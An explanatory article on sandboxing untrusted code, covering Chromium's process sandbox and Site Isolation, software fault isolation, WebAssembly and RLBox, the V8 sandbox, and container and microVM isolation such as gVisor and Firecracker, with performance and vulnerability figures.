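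When Google released Chrome in 2008, most browsers still ran as a single process. An attacker who found one serious flaw in the code for decoding images could often read and change everything the user could. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes Chrome's new design, which they had worked on at Google.

### The work each process does

Barth and colleagues assumed that an attacker owns a website, can get people to visit it and knows an unpatched flaw that gives the attacker control of the renderer. The first two were cheap. A domain name with a security certificate cost about $5, and an earlier study had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. The design is meant to stop this attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user types into other programs, or reading files on the disk.

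The renderer therefore does the riskiest work, including parsing HTML, decoding images and running JavaScript. It turns a page into a picture, which the browser process copies to the screen. A renderer decodes even a site's tiny icon. The browser process downloads the icon, sends it to the renderer and gets back plain pixels.

The browser process also decides what reaches the renderer. It receives all the keystrokes meant for the browser and forwards only those typed into the page. When Ana wants to upload a photo, the browser process shows the file dialog and lets that renderer upload the one file she picks. Otherwise, a hijacked renderer could upload files she hadn't chosen, such as her tax return. The browser process saves downloads in a designated folder and refuses certain file names that have a special meaning in Windows. Any renderer may request web addresses, but most may not request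 addresses that point to the user's disk.

### Five design principles

Chromium's design document for the Windows sandbox starts from the principle "Do not re-invent the wheel". The operating system already protects files and other objects, so developers should use that protection instead of adding their own security model to the kernel. Chromium's Windows sandbox runs entirely outside the kernel, unlike J2 and Ostia, which both needed new kernel modules.

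The principle of least privilege applies to the controlling process as well as to the sandboxed code, so the sandbox must work for a user who cannot become administrator.

Another principle is to assume that sandboxed code is malicious. The developers treat a process as hostile once it has made a few early calls in its main function, although in practice an attacker could take over only after the process accepts its first outside data. They therefore don't need to detect when an attack begins, and a renderer runs under the same restrictions whether or not its page is malicious.

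"Be nimble" concerns speed. Well-behaved code does not try to open resources it is not allowed to have, so the sandbox should hardly slow it down. A delay is acceptable in exceptional cases, when the code needs a sensitive resource once, under supervision.

The last principle is "Emulation is not security". The developers argue that emulators and virtual machines do not provide security by themselves, and that the sandbox's security should not depend on emulating, translating or patching code. Chromium does patch some Windows functions inside its sandboxed processes, but not for security.

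### How a renderer starts on Windows

In Chromium's terminology, the process in control is the broker and the sandboxed process is the target. The browser process is always the broker, and renderers are normally targets. A target starts as follows:

1. The broker sets the policy. It picks one of seven levels for the access token and one of five for the job object, then chooses an integrity level and decides whether to use a separate desktop. It can also add exceptions, such as a file the target may read. It cannot change these exceptions once the target is running.
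2. The broker starts the target with two tokens. The process has the restricted token it will keep, but its first thread temporarily uses a token with nearly all of the user's rights.
3. The first thread loads system libraries and finishes setting up. Windows opens many files and other objects at this stage, most of them undocumented, and any update may change them. Listing them all as exceptions would be difficult.
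4. The target calls a function named LowerToken, which permanently discards the stronger token. It should do this before it handles any untrusted data.
5. If the target needs anything else, the broker opens it and copies the handle into the target.

The developers warn that the target must close any sensitive handles before it calls LowerToken, because an attacker could use one left open to escape the sandbox.

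Renderers normally get the strictest settings:

| Setting | Renderer's value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| User and groups | All deny-only, except the SID of the logon session | Permissions given to Ana or her groups no longer help the renderer |
| Restricting SIDs | Only the null SID, S-1-0-0 | The second access check fails for almost everything |
| Privileges | None | The renderer has no special powers over the system |
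| Integrity level | Untrusted, the lowest | It cannot write to ordinary objects, even if their ACLs allow it |
| Job object | One process per job | It cannot start another program, and further limits block the clipboard and system-wide settings |
| Desktop | Separate and never visible | It cannot watch Ana's other windows or send them messages |

As Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explained, the null SID provides most of the containment because nobody ever gives it any permissions. The developers call the integrity level somewhat redundant, but they keep it as an extra layer because it has no visible effect on speed. They can also cut off direct network access by adding AppContainer's restrictions to the token without granting any capabilities.

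According to the design document, Chromium does not use the job object to limit processor time or memory, so these settings do little against a page that wastes resources.

### A request to open one file

Some code in a target may expect to open files itself and could take a lot of work to rewrite, so the broker can make an exception for it. In the developers' example, a rule lets the target read any file in c:\temp\app_log whose name begins with "d" and ends in ".dmp".

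Suppose the code asks Windows to open domino.dmp in that folder. Inside the target, Chromium has replaced the function that opens files with its own version, according to Chromium's source code. This version checks the request against a local copy of the policy, which avoids sending the broker requests that are bound to fail. The file name matches, so the function forwards the request to the broker. The broker checks the policy again, opens the file with its own rights and returns a handle. The code can then read the file as if Windows had opened it in the usual way. If the code had asked for Ana's thesis, no rule would have matched, and the request would have failed.

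A hijacked target can remove the replacement function, which lies in its own memory, and ask the kernel directly for the thesis. The kernel compares the thesis's access list with the target's token and refuses. The target can also skip the local policy check and send the broker a forbidden file name, but the broker checks the name itself. The developers therefore write that interception "does not provide security". It only keeps existing code working, as Ostia's library did.

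Janus had to intercept the viewer's calls to provide protection, because the viewer ran with all of Ana's rights. In Chromium, the kernel denies access by default, so a call that escapes interception fails.

An attacker may still exploit a flaw in the broker through the messages it accepts. Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ* admits this, but argues that a message channel is much easier to write and check than a browser engine. It advises developers to keep the channel as simple as possible and have others review it.

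### The same division on Linux and macOS

*Linux Sandboxing* describes the two layers Chromium uses on Linux. The first cuts the renderer off from most resources by giving it separate network and process namespaces and an empty root directory. Since version 43, Chromium has set this up through unprivileged user namespaces if the kernel supports them, and otherwise through a helper with administrator rights. The second layer is a seccomp filter.

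Chromium's developers found it hard to rely on seccomp alone. Two processes may run under different filters, and the sandbox fails if the more restricted one can tamper with the other, for example through debugging calls or, less obviously, by opening the special files through which Linux exposes running processes. The first layer prevents such tampering. It also blocks network access, which is hard to do with a filter. When the filter stops a call, code inside the process can forward the request to a broker, so existing code can keep working here too.

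On macOS, Chromium uses Seatbelt profiles that deny everything they do not explicitly allow. It used to let each new process prepare itself before entering the sandbox, much as it still does on Windows. *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc* (by Chromium developers kerrnel and rsesek) explains why Chromium stopped doing this. During the preparation, Apple's libraries acquired an unknown set of resources that changed with each version of macOS, so nobody could say exactly what a renderer could access.

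Now a small helper program receives the profile from the browser process and applies it to itself before loading most of Chromium and most of Apple's libraries. The profile must list every resource that these libraries need, so a macOS update can break the browser. The developers accept this risk because they can check the list for each new version. By January 2025 they had moved every type of process to the new method except the GPU process, which draws graphics.

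### Processes that keep more rights

Several other processes have more rights than a renderer. Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, last updated for version 128, lists the main ones:

| Process | Where it runs without a sandbox |
|---|---|
| Browser process | Everywhere |
| Network service | Windows, Linux and Android |
| GPU process | Linux (except ChromeOS) and Android |
| Service that runs AI models on the device | Linux (except ChromeOS) and Android |
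| Video capture | Almost everywhere |

The Linux documentation describes a seccomp filter for the GPU process. But that process is unsandboxed on ordinary Linux systems according to this list, which developers use to judge how serious a flaw is.

The network service is the most awkward entry because it handles data directly from untrusted servers. It parses the headers of each response and often decompresses the body. Barth and colleagues acknowledged this exception in 2008, when the browser process did the work. They thought that moving it to the renderer would make the network code slower and more complicated. In early 2026, Google's Chrome Security team was still experimenting with a sandbox for the service on Windows (Bawa, 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*).

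Plug-ins used to be another large exception. In 2008, plug-ins such as Flash ran with all the user's rights by default because their makers expected them to be able to use the camera, write files and update themselves. Chromium has since dropped support for that older type of plug-in and sandboxes all the remaining ones.

The developers also want to run less code in the GPU process. *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) reports progress towards moving ANGLE, a library that handles 3D graphics for web pages, into the renderer's sandbox. An attacker who took over ANGLE would then gain much less.

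### The count of past vulnerabilities

To estimate how much the sandbox would help, Barth and colleagues collected the 129 vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched between July 2007 and July 2008. For each, they determined which part of Chromium would have contained the same flaw and whether an attacker could have used it to run their own code.

| | Renderer | Browser process | Unclassified | Total |
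|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
| Those that let an attacker run code | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

The sandbox would have contained 38 of the 54 most serious flaws, or about 70%. An attacker would still have controlled the renderer, but could have reached the user's files only through the browser process. This figure counts the five unclassified flaws as not contained. That seems fair because four of them involved ActiveX, Internet Explorer's plug-in technology, and Chromium then ran plug-ins outside the sandbox.

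Moving more code into the sandbox would not have helped much with the remaining flaws. Of the 11 in the browser process, eight arose because the browser did not properly check the data it passed to system calls. Some part of the browser must have the rights to make those calls.

Barth and colleagues admitted that counting vulnerabilities is an imperfect measure. For example, a single entry for Firefox could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs. The count also reflects past attacks on browsers that mostly had no such sandbox. An attacker who faces a sandbox has a reason to look for a second flaw, in the browser process or the kernel, and the count doesn't measure how often that search would succeed.

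They also had an example from Chromium itself. Shortly before the first public test version, they learned that its XML parser could let a page pull in content from other addresses. When they tried this, the browser process refused to hand over local files. But it fetched content from other websites, as it would for any renderer, so the sandbox did not protect private pages the user could see on those sites.

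### Giving each site its own process

Barth and colleagues left this gap deliberately. Web pages routinely include pictures, scripts and whole frames from other sites, and they did not want to break these pages, so they trusted the renderer to keep sites apart. An attacker who took over the renderer could obtain the user's login cookies for every website and read every password saved in the browser.

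Google later closed most of the gap by locking each renderer to a single site. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes the project, which took five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code. A site is a protocol plus a registered domain, so https://mail.example.com and https://shop.example.com are the same site. A finer division could have disrupted up to 13.4% of page loads, because pages at different addresses within a site could use a feature called document.domain to access each other.

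Suppose Ana visits a news page that contains a frame from her bank. Before Site Isolation, the page and the frame could share a renderer, and an attacker who took it over could read the bank's page in its memory. Now the frame runs in a separate process. The browser process records which site each renderer belongs to and checks the renderer's requests against that record. If the news renderer requests the bank's cookies, the browser process denies the request. It can also shut the renderer down, since a properly working renderer would not send such a request.

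Separate processes are not enough, because a page can still request data from another site as if it were a picture or a script. The picture would fail to display, but Ana's account data would already be in the wrong renderer's memory. Chrome therefore blocks responses in HTML, XML and JSON, the formats that usually carry private data, before they reach a renderer for another site. Servers often label scripts as HTML by mistake, so Chrome first checks the beginning of the response to confirm its type. It blocks fewer than 1% of responses this way, compared with 20% if it relied on the labels alone.

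Pictures, scripts and style sheets from other sites still enter the renderer, since ordinary pages depend on them.

### Why Spectre made this urgent

Google had planned Site Isolation as a defence against hijacked renderers. Then, in January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a type of attack that does not require a flaw in the browser.

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its cache, a small and very fast memory. A program can detect these traces by measuring how long it takes to read data. Researchers showed that even a script in a web page could use them to read other data in the same process. If a browser kept several sites in one process, a script from any of them might read the others' secrets.

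At first, browser makers made their clocks less precise and changed how they compiled scripts. Reis and colleagues considered both measures inadequate. Scripts can build their own clocks or amplify timing differences, consistent with Lampson's earlier warning that noise does not close a channel. The compiler changes slowed some programs by up to 15% and still missed some variants of the attack. Site Isolation keeps most of the data worth stealing in other processes, although it does not stop the leak inside a process. This allowed Chrome to restore the precise clocks and remove the compiler changes.

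Some related attacks read the memory of other processes or the kernel. Site Isolation does not stop these attacks, so processor and operating system makers have to prevent them.

### What the extra processes cost

Over two weeks in October 2018, Reis and colleagues compared two equal groups of Chrome 69 users on Windows, one with Site Isolation and one without. The 99th percentile in the table is the value that only 1% of measurements exceeded.

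| Measurement | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderers, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderers, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same for "back" and "forward", 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

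Memory use rose by 9% to 13%, much less than the number of processes did. Each renderer had less to do, and the median renderer's memory use fell by about half. Chrome also saves memory by letting frames from the same site share a process, even across tabs. The increase can be far larger for a page loaded alone, with no other tabs to share processes with. In a laboratory test, one page that needed ten renderers used 89% more memory.

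Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show content. Chrome hides most of the delay by starting the new process while it waits for the network, and by keeping a spare process ready. The delay is more noticeable when going back to an earlier page, because that often doesn't require waiting for the network.

The benefits are harder to measure. Between 2014 and 2018, Chrome's developers received reports of 94 bugs that let one site read another's documents. Site Isolation blocks such bugs, except where it has known gaps. They received two such reports in the six months after its launch, down from nine in the six months before, though these numbers are small. Reis and colleagues expected attention to shift to other flaws, such as mistakes that put two sites in the same process or attacks on the images that Site Isolation leaves unprotected.

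### Changes since the launch

Chrome 67 made Site Isolation the default for all sites on desktop computers, and Chrome 77 made it the default on Android for sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* shows that this difference remains. Android devices with less than about 2 GB of memory have no Site Isolation, and neither does Chrome on iPhones, which has to use Apple's browser engine. Bawa (2025) reported in *Q2 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* that, since 2025, people who turn on Android's Advanced Protection Mode get Site Isolation for all sites.

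On desktops, Google is testing whether it can give every origin its own process, which would separate mail.example.com from shop.example.com. The main reason for grouping such origins in one process has weakened, because Chromium now disables changes to document.domain by default. Memory use is still a concern, and in 2025 the team limited the experiment to more powerful computers.

The team has also begun to replace some of the most sensitive code. Chrome 139 moved the decoding of PNG pictures to a library that prevents most memory errors, and the team hopes to do the same for all image formats, which would give attackers fewer ways to take over a renderer. Bawa (2026) reported in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* that in late 2025 the developers began rewriting the part of the browser process that decides which site's data a renderer may have. They are moving it from C++ to Rust, a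 language that rules out most memory errors, and by April 2026 they were testing the new version in Canary, Chrome's earliest public test release.

A safer language will not by itself correct a mistaken decision about what a renderer may do. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7909* (May 2026) described a flaw that let an attacker who already controlled a renderer bypass Site Isolation, and classified it as a protection mechanism failure. Google fixed it in Chrome 148. Bawa reported that the team was receiving more security bugs because AI models had become good at finding them, and that it was looking for design changes that would make whole categories of bug less likely.

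## Can untrusted code be confined without giving it its own process?

Site Isolation keeps websites in separate processes, but the libraries that decode fonts, sounds and XML still share memory with the rest of the renderer. A flaw in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole renderer. Moving each library into its own process would use more memory and replace quick function calls with slower messages between processes. The alternative is to isolate each library inside the renderer's process.

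### Software fault isolation

In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues rewrote the machine code of an untrusted module so that it could write and jump only within its own part of the address space, called a fault domain. All addresses in a region of a fault domain begin with the same bits, and the rewritten code forces each address to begin with those bits before writing to it.

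Suppose addresses have 32 bits and the module's data occupies the 16 MB from 0x50000000 to 0x50FFFFFF. These numbers are hexadecimal, so each digit stands for four bits, and every address in the region begins with the digits 50. Two extra instructions confine each write:

| Step | Address inside the region | Address outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| The module computes an address | 0x5012ABCD | 0x7312ABCD |
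| AND with 0x00FFFFFF clears the first eight bits | 0x0012ABCD | 0x0012ABCD |
| OR with 0x50000000 sets them to 50 | 0x5012ABCD | 0x5012ABCD |

The added instructions leave a legitimate address unchanged and redirect any other address into the module's own data, so the module can damage itself but not the program around it. They confine jumps in the same way, to a separate region for code. The module cannot write to that region, so it cannot remove the added instructions.

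A hostile module might still jump straight to a write and skip the two instructions before it. Wahbe and colleagues prevented this from causing a write outside the region by reserving a few of the processor's registers for masked addresses. Only the masking instructions may change these registers, so they always hold an address inside the region, wherever the module jumps. The module cannot make system calls directly and has to go through trusted code in the same process.

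The extra instructions slowed test programs by about 4% on average, so a module that computes for one second would take about 40 milliseconds longer. If a call to another process took 10 microseconds longer than a call within the same process, 4,000 calls would add the same 40 milliseconds. Masking would therefore be faster than a separate process only if the module and the main program exchanged more than about 4,000 calls per second of computation.

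That figure covers only writes and jumps. Masking reads as well adds considerably more overhead, because programs read memory much more often than they write it. Without read masking, the module can read all of the main program's data, though it can't change it.

McCamant and Morrisett pointed out in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the original method also suited only RISC processors, whose instructions all have the same length. On the processors in most personal computers the length varies, so a jump into the middle of one instruction can make the processor run a different, unchecked one. In 2006 they solved this by padding the code so that jumps could land only at regular intervals, where an instruction always begins.

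A separate checker can examine the rewritten code before the host loads it and reject any write or jump that lacks its mask, so the host does not have to trust the tool that rewrote the code. The checker can be small. Lecture notes from the University of Washington list two with formal proofs, PittSFIeld and RockSalt.

### Java put the checks in its library

Java confines memory access through the language. A Java program cannot turn a number into a memory address, and the runtime checks every array index. Java programs arrive as bytecode, which is instructions for an imaginary processor, and the runtime checks that it follows the rules before running it. Applets could therefore share a process with the browser's Java runtime without reading or overwriting its memory.

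A separate component, the Security Manager, controlled which files an applet could open. It dates from Java's first version. Before Java's standard library opened a file or a network connection for a program, it called the Security Manager to check that this was allowed. By default, the Security Manager checked every function in the chain of calls that had led to the request, and refused unless all of them had permission. Otherwise an applet could have used a more trusted function to open a file for it. When the library needed to open a file that the applet could not, such as a font, it had to mark that operation as privileged.

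This was hard to keep secure because the checks were scattered through a large and growing library. Every function that reached the operating system needed a check, and every privileged operation had to be safe whatever an applet passed to it. The kernel could not catch mistakes, because the applet and the runtime ran as a single process with all of the user's rights. If a function lacked a check, the applet's request succeeded, whereas in Chromium the kernel would have blocked it.

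OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) marked the Security Manager for removal. It had long since stopped being the main protection for Java on users' computers, and few people used it on servers, yet it still took a lot of work to maintain. Java 24, released in March 2025, disabled it permanently. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley expected this to make no difference to the vast majority of applications.

Developers can no longer turn on the Security Manager, either on the command line or while a program runs. According to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, Java 24 ignores its settings and no longer includes the system policy file. The Security Manager's functions remain for now, but Oracle plans to remove them in a later release. OpenJDK's *Implement JEP 486* says that libraries that follow the recommended patterns can keep calling them. Anyone confining a Java program now has to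 do so from outside, for example with the operating system's mechanisms.

### From Native Client to WebAssembly

Others continued with machine code. *Omniware*, by Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe, describes a system for web programs that two of the inventors of software fault isolation helped to build. The same compiled module could run on different kinds of computer, and the host could control precisely which of the host's resources the module used.

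Google's Native Client brought the approach to Chrome in 2011. It let web pages run compiled C and C++ programs at close to full speed. Developers had to use a special compiler that arranged instructions in blocks of 32 bytes and allowed computed jumps only to the start of a block. Before running a program, Chrome checked the machine code and rejected anything that broke the rules. The program also ran inside an ordinary process sandbox, in case the check had a flaw. Other browser makers did not adopt Native Client, and in 2017 Google announced that it would drop it for WebAssembly, which the major browsers had developed together.

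WebAssembly is a bytecode, like Java's, but it is much closer to machine code, and compilers can produce it from C, C++, Rust and many other languages. The browser validates a module and then translates it into machine code, adding the necessary checks itself.

A module's memory is a single block of bytes, numbered from zero. The module uses positions in this block, never real addresses. If the block has 65,536 bytes, a four-byte read at position 65,532 returns the last four bytes. The same read at position 65,533 would extend one byte past the end, so the runtime stops the module with an error. Software fault isolation would have redirected such an access and let the module continue. Runtimes can often avoid an explicit check by reserving enough address space for every position the module could specify and making the unused part inaccessible. The processor then detects out-of-bounds accesses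 without slowing valid ones.

Most of a module's function calls name a fixed function, so the browser can check them before the module runs. If the module chooses a function while running, it gives a position in a table, and the runtime checks that the position exists and that the function there takes the expected types of argument. The module cannot overwrite its own code or the addresses to which functions return, because both are stored outside the numbered block.

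A module also has no instruction for opening a file, contacting a server or making any other system call. It can do these things only through functions the host gives it at the start, much as a process in Capsicum has only the descriptors it was given. A module that receives no functions can only compute and leave results in its own memory. The host's functions therefore make up most of the attack surface. A host that provides a function for opening any file by name gives the module access to the whole disk. Even a module with no host functions can run forever unless the host interrupts it.

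### RLBox in Firefox

Firefox uses WebAssembly to confine parts of itself. A framework called RLBox, which *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* introduced in 2020, helps developers move an existing library into a sandbox. Firefox first used it for Graphite, a font library, on Mac and Linux. In December 2021, Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) announced that Firefox 95 would isolate five libraries on desktops and phones. Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* now lists six:

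| Library | Job |
|---|---|
| Graphite | Shapes text in fonts with complex scripts |
| Woff2 | Unpacks compressed web fonts |
| Expat | Reads XML |
| Hunspell | Checks spelling |
| Ogg | Reads a format for sound and video files |
| SoundTouch | Changes the speed and pitch of sound |

Mozilla's build system compiles each library to WebAssembly, translates the result back into C, and compiles that C along with the rest of Firefox. The translated C keeps the limits on memory and calls, so Firefox gets ordinary machine code with the checks built in and needs no WebAssembly runtime for these libraries.

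Each use of a library can have a separate sandbox. Firefox runs Graphite in a separate sandbox for each font, so an attacker who takes over Graphite through a hostile font cannot alter the copy that handles another font. It runs Hunspell in a separate sandbox for each dictionary. Hunspell has to read dictionary files but cannot open them, so Firefox gives it functions that do the reading.

The harder job is handling the data that a sandboxed library returns. Suppose a hijacked font library returns a count of four billion characters for a font, and Firefox uses that number to find a position in its own memory. The attacker would then have escaped the sandbox without breaking any rule of WebAssembly. RLBox marks every value from a sandbox as tainted by giving it a special C++ type. If a developer uses a tainted value where the code requires an ordinary one, Firefox does not compile. The developer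 must first write a check, for example that the number falls within the table it refers to. RLBox also performs some checks itself while the program runs, such as whether an address from the library lies inside the sandbox.

Stefan, an RLBox researcher at UC San Diego, said that without these types it would be extremely difficult to get developers to put all the right checks in all the right places. The types can reveal a missing check, but they don't show whether a check is correct. Mozilla therefore offers to pay researchers who get past the sandbox, even if they haven't found a flaw in the library inside it.

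RLBox's developers tested it on demanding libraries for images, video, sound and decompression. They found modest, short-lived overheads and only a minor effect on page load times. But Firefox does not isolate its JPEG and PNG decoding libraries by default.

### The V8 sandbox in Chromium

A JavaScript engine is much harder to separate from a browser than a font library is, because scripts constantly use the browser's own objects. Attackers also often target V8, the engine in Chromium. According to V8's developers, every attack on Chrome that Google caught between 2021 and 2023 began with a memory error in a renderer, and 60% of those errors were in V8.

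Rewriting V8 in a safer language would not solve the problem. V8 compiles scripts into machine code while they run, and roughly half of the flaws that people had found and exploited were in its compilers. If a compiler wrongly omits a necessary check, the machine code it produces is unsafe, whatever language the compiler was written in. *The V8 Sandbox* (Groß, 2026) describes Google's answer as a change of goal, in which the sandbox tries to contain the damage from compiler errors rather than guarantee that the compiler is correct.

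V8 reserves one terabyte of address space, most of it unused, and keeps nearly all the objects that scripts use there. A reference from one of these objects to another is a 40-bit distance from the start of the region. Because 2⁴⁰ bytes is one terabyte, even a reference that an attacker has altered still points inside the region. A reference to an object outside the region is an index into a protected table, much like a Unix file descriptor. These measures slow typical work by about 1% or less.

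The design is meant to stop an attacker who already controls everything inside the region from corrupting memory outside it. It is not meant to keep the rest of the process secret. The V8 documentation assumes that attackers can read memory outside the region, for instance through side channels in the processor.

The remaining danger is that V8's trusted code has to read data from the region. If it uses a count from an altered object without checking it, it may write past the end of its own memory. RLBox's types address the same problem in Firefox. Bars, Bernhard and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, tested V8's boundary by altering values as trusted code loaded them from the region. They found 19 security bugs and reported them to Google. Some were races in which trusted code read a value twice and the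 value could change between reads, a form of the gap between check and use that also affected Janus.

V8's developers nevertheless expect the sandbox to be easier to defend than V8 itself. Nearly all the sandbox failures they had seen by 2024 were simple memory errors, such as a missing length check, and safer languages and automatic checks can prevent such errors. Many of the bugs that Bars and colleagues found were also of familiar kinds.

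Chrome has enabled the sandbox by default on 64-bit computers and phones since about 2022, but Google does not yet seem to rely on it fully. In late 2024, Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered $20,000 for a controlled write outside the sandbox, but stated that the sandbox was not yet a full security boundary. In August 2026, Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* still rated memory corruption in V8 as high severity. They lower the rating for bugs in a graphics compiler on macOS because it runs in its own sandboxed process.

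Bawa reported that by the end of 2025 the team had built a verifier for V8's bytecode, to ensure that running the bytecode could not corrupt memory outside the sandbox. The team planned to ship the verifier where it did not slow V8 too much. It also had a prototype that used hardware support. On 3 September 2026, Google fixed a V8 flaw that attackers were already using (Constantin, 2026, *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw*).

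### What these methods still depend on

Where the hardware does not enforce the boundary, the tools that produce the code must enforce it correctly. A mistake in a WebAssembly compiler can let a module access memory anywhere in the process. How serious this is depends on who chooses the code. When a browser runs WebAssembly from a web page, the attacker writes the module and can search for code that the compiler handles wrongly. Mozilla chooses the code for Firefox's font library and the attacker supplies only the font, so a compiler mistake matters only if it affects that library. A checker like Native Client's makes the sandbox less dependent on the compiler, but the checker must itself be correct.

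Side channels such as Spectre remain a risk even if every tool is correct, because code and secrets in the same process share an address space. This is why Chromium needs Site Isolation as well as the V8 sandbox. A library that handles one page's fonts could expose less data than a module that shares a process with another customer's encryption keys.

Existing programs usually need recompiling too, which rules out most programs whose source code the user doesn't have. Bubblewrap, by contrast, can confine Ana's document viewer as it is. Even with the source code, Firefox's developers had to change every place where the browser exchanged data with an isolated library. The result may also not work on every processor. Firefox builds the six libraries as ordinary machine code, with no sandbox, on processors that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from most.

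## When is untrusted code given a virtual machine?

A program confined by seccomp, Landlock or an AppContainer still depends on the host's kernel, whereas a program in a virtual machine has its own kernel.

Suppose Ana runs her picture converter in a virtual machine. When the converter opens holiday.heic, the guest's kernel handles the system call and looks for the file on a virtual disk. The virtual machine monitor, a process on the host, receives a request for certain numbered blocks and reads them from one large file that stands in for the disk. The hypervisor, with help from the processor, keeps the guest inside its own memory. An attacker who takes over the converter and then the guest's kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or a virtual device to reach Ana's other files. Researchers have found such flaws, but an attacker inside the guest can try far fewer kinds of request than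 one whose program can call the host's kernel directly.

### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

An ordinary container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel and are confined by namespaces and control groups. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift noted in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020) that Docker's default filter blocked only 44 of about 350 Linux system calls.

Google's gVisor runs a second kernel as an ordinary program called the Sentry, which intercepts the container's system calls and carries out most of them itself. According to Google Cloud, the developers wrote it in Go because Go prevents many memory errors. The Sentry runs under a seccomp filter and cannot open the host's files, so a separate process opens permitted files for it, much as Ostia's agents did. An attacker who takes over the Sentry therefore gains few rights.

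Firecracker runs a real Linux kernel in a stripped-down virtual machine, or microVM. Amazon built it for Lambda, a cloud service that runs many customers' short programs on shared computers. Lambda first used traditional virtual machines because containers did not isolate customers strongly enough, but the virtual machines could not scale as fast as customers wanted (Amazon Science, *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work*, 2020). Firecracker gives the guest only a few virtual devices, chiefly a disk and a network card, and runs under its own seccomp filter. By 2020 it supported trillions of requests a month (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, *Firecracker*, 2020).

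A full virtual machine imitates a more complete computer. QEMU, a widely used program for this, can run other operating systems, such as Android.

### How much of the host stays exposed

The three designs differ most clearly in the system calls that can reach the host's kernel. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) examined five products with default settings on one Linux server. Firecracker's filter allowed 55 calls and gVisor's allowed 84, while Daytona, which is based on ordinary containers, applied no filter. In a test with a Python script that loaded two large libraries, Firecracker used 13 different host calls, gVisor 41 and the container 62.

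Anjali and colleagues counted how many of the Linux kernel's 806,318 lines ran on the host during processor, network, memory and file tests of ten minutes each. The tests used 63,163 lines without a sandbox, 77,392 in Firecracker, 90,595 in containers and 91,161 in gVisor. The extra kernels in Firecracker and gVisor did not reduce the amount of host code in use, partly because virtualization needs kernel code of its own and partly because gVisor still relies on many of the same host functions as a container.

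This count covers the code that well-behaved programs ran. A filter mainly blocks calls that an attacker might make but such programs rarely do, so these tests could not measure most of its benefit. Anjali and colleagues regarded the line counts as only a hint about security. The counts do suggest that a program allowed only a few calls can still run a lot of kernel code.

### Startup, memory and speed

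The figures below come from different computers and years, so small differences between columns mean little.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker | Full virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The host's kernel | The Sentry, then a filtered host kernel | A guest kernel, then a few virtual devices and the hypervisor | The same, with more virtual devices |
| Startup | 44–65 ms for the basic step, 0.6–1.2 s through Docker | About 0.1 s more than Docker alone, including removal | About 125 ms | About twice as long with QEMU |
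| Memory for the boundary | No second kernel | 15 MB by design | 3 MB, plus the guest's memory | 131 MB with QEMU, plus the guest's memory |
| Main slowdowns | Very small | Opening files, large transfers | Network delay, disk reads | Highest overhead of the four |

Runc, the component that creates containers for Docker, has the shortest container startup time. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) measured 44 milliseconds on a virtual machine with one processor core and about 65 on one with several. Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, timed the whole process through Docker on rented servers. Startup took 1,157 milliseconds with a hard disk and about half as long with a solid-state drive. The size of the container's files hardly affected the time. Docker's own preparations thus take much longer than setting up the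 boundary.

*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that creating and destroying a container took 1.117 seconds with gVisor and 1.014 with runc in repeated tests. *Paper Notes* (Lin, 2026) summarises the Firecracker measurements by Amazon's engineers, who launched 50 microVMs in parallel and found that 99% started within 146 milliseconds. A microVM can therefore start sooner than a Docker container, although Docker's time includes work that the Firecracker figure leaves out. The memory figures for Firecracker and QEMU come from *Firecracker* (2020), a blog summary of the same research.

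Pure computation ran at about the same speed on every platform that Anjali and colleagues tested. The slowdown appears when a program uses files or the network. Young and colleagues found that opening and closing a file on the host took 518 microseconds under gVisor and 2.4 in an ordinary container. At that rate, a software build that opened 10,000 files would take about five seconds longer. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes much of the file-access overhead to code that still needs improvement, so the gap may have narrowed since 2019.

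On a 10-gigabit network link, gVisor transferred only 0.8 gigabits a second, while Firecracker matched the host. But a message and its reply took 371 microseconds under Firecracker and 149 in a container, because Firecracker's packets passed through two kernels. According to Lin, Firecracker was also limited to about 13,000 small disk reads, or roughly 50 MB, a second. It recorded high file-writing speeds in tests by Anjali and colleagues only because it did not force the data onto the disk.

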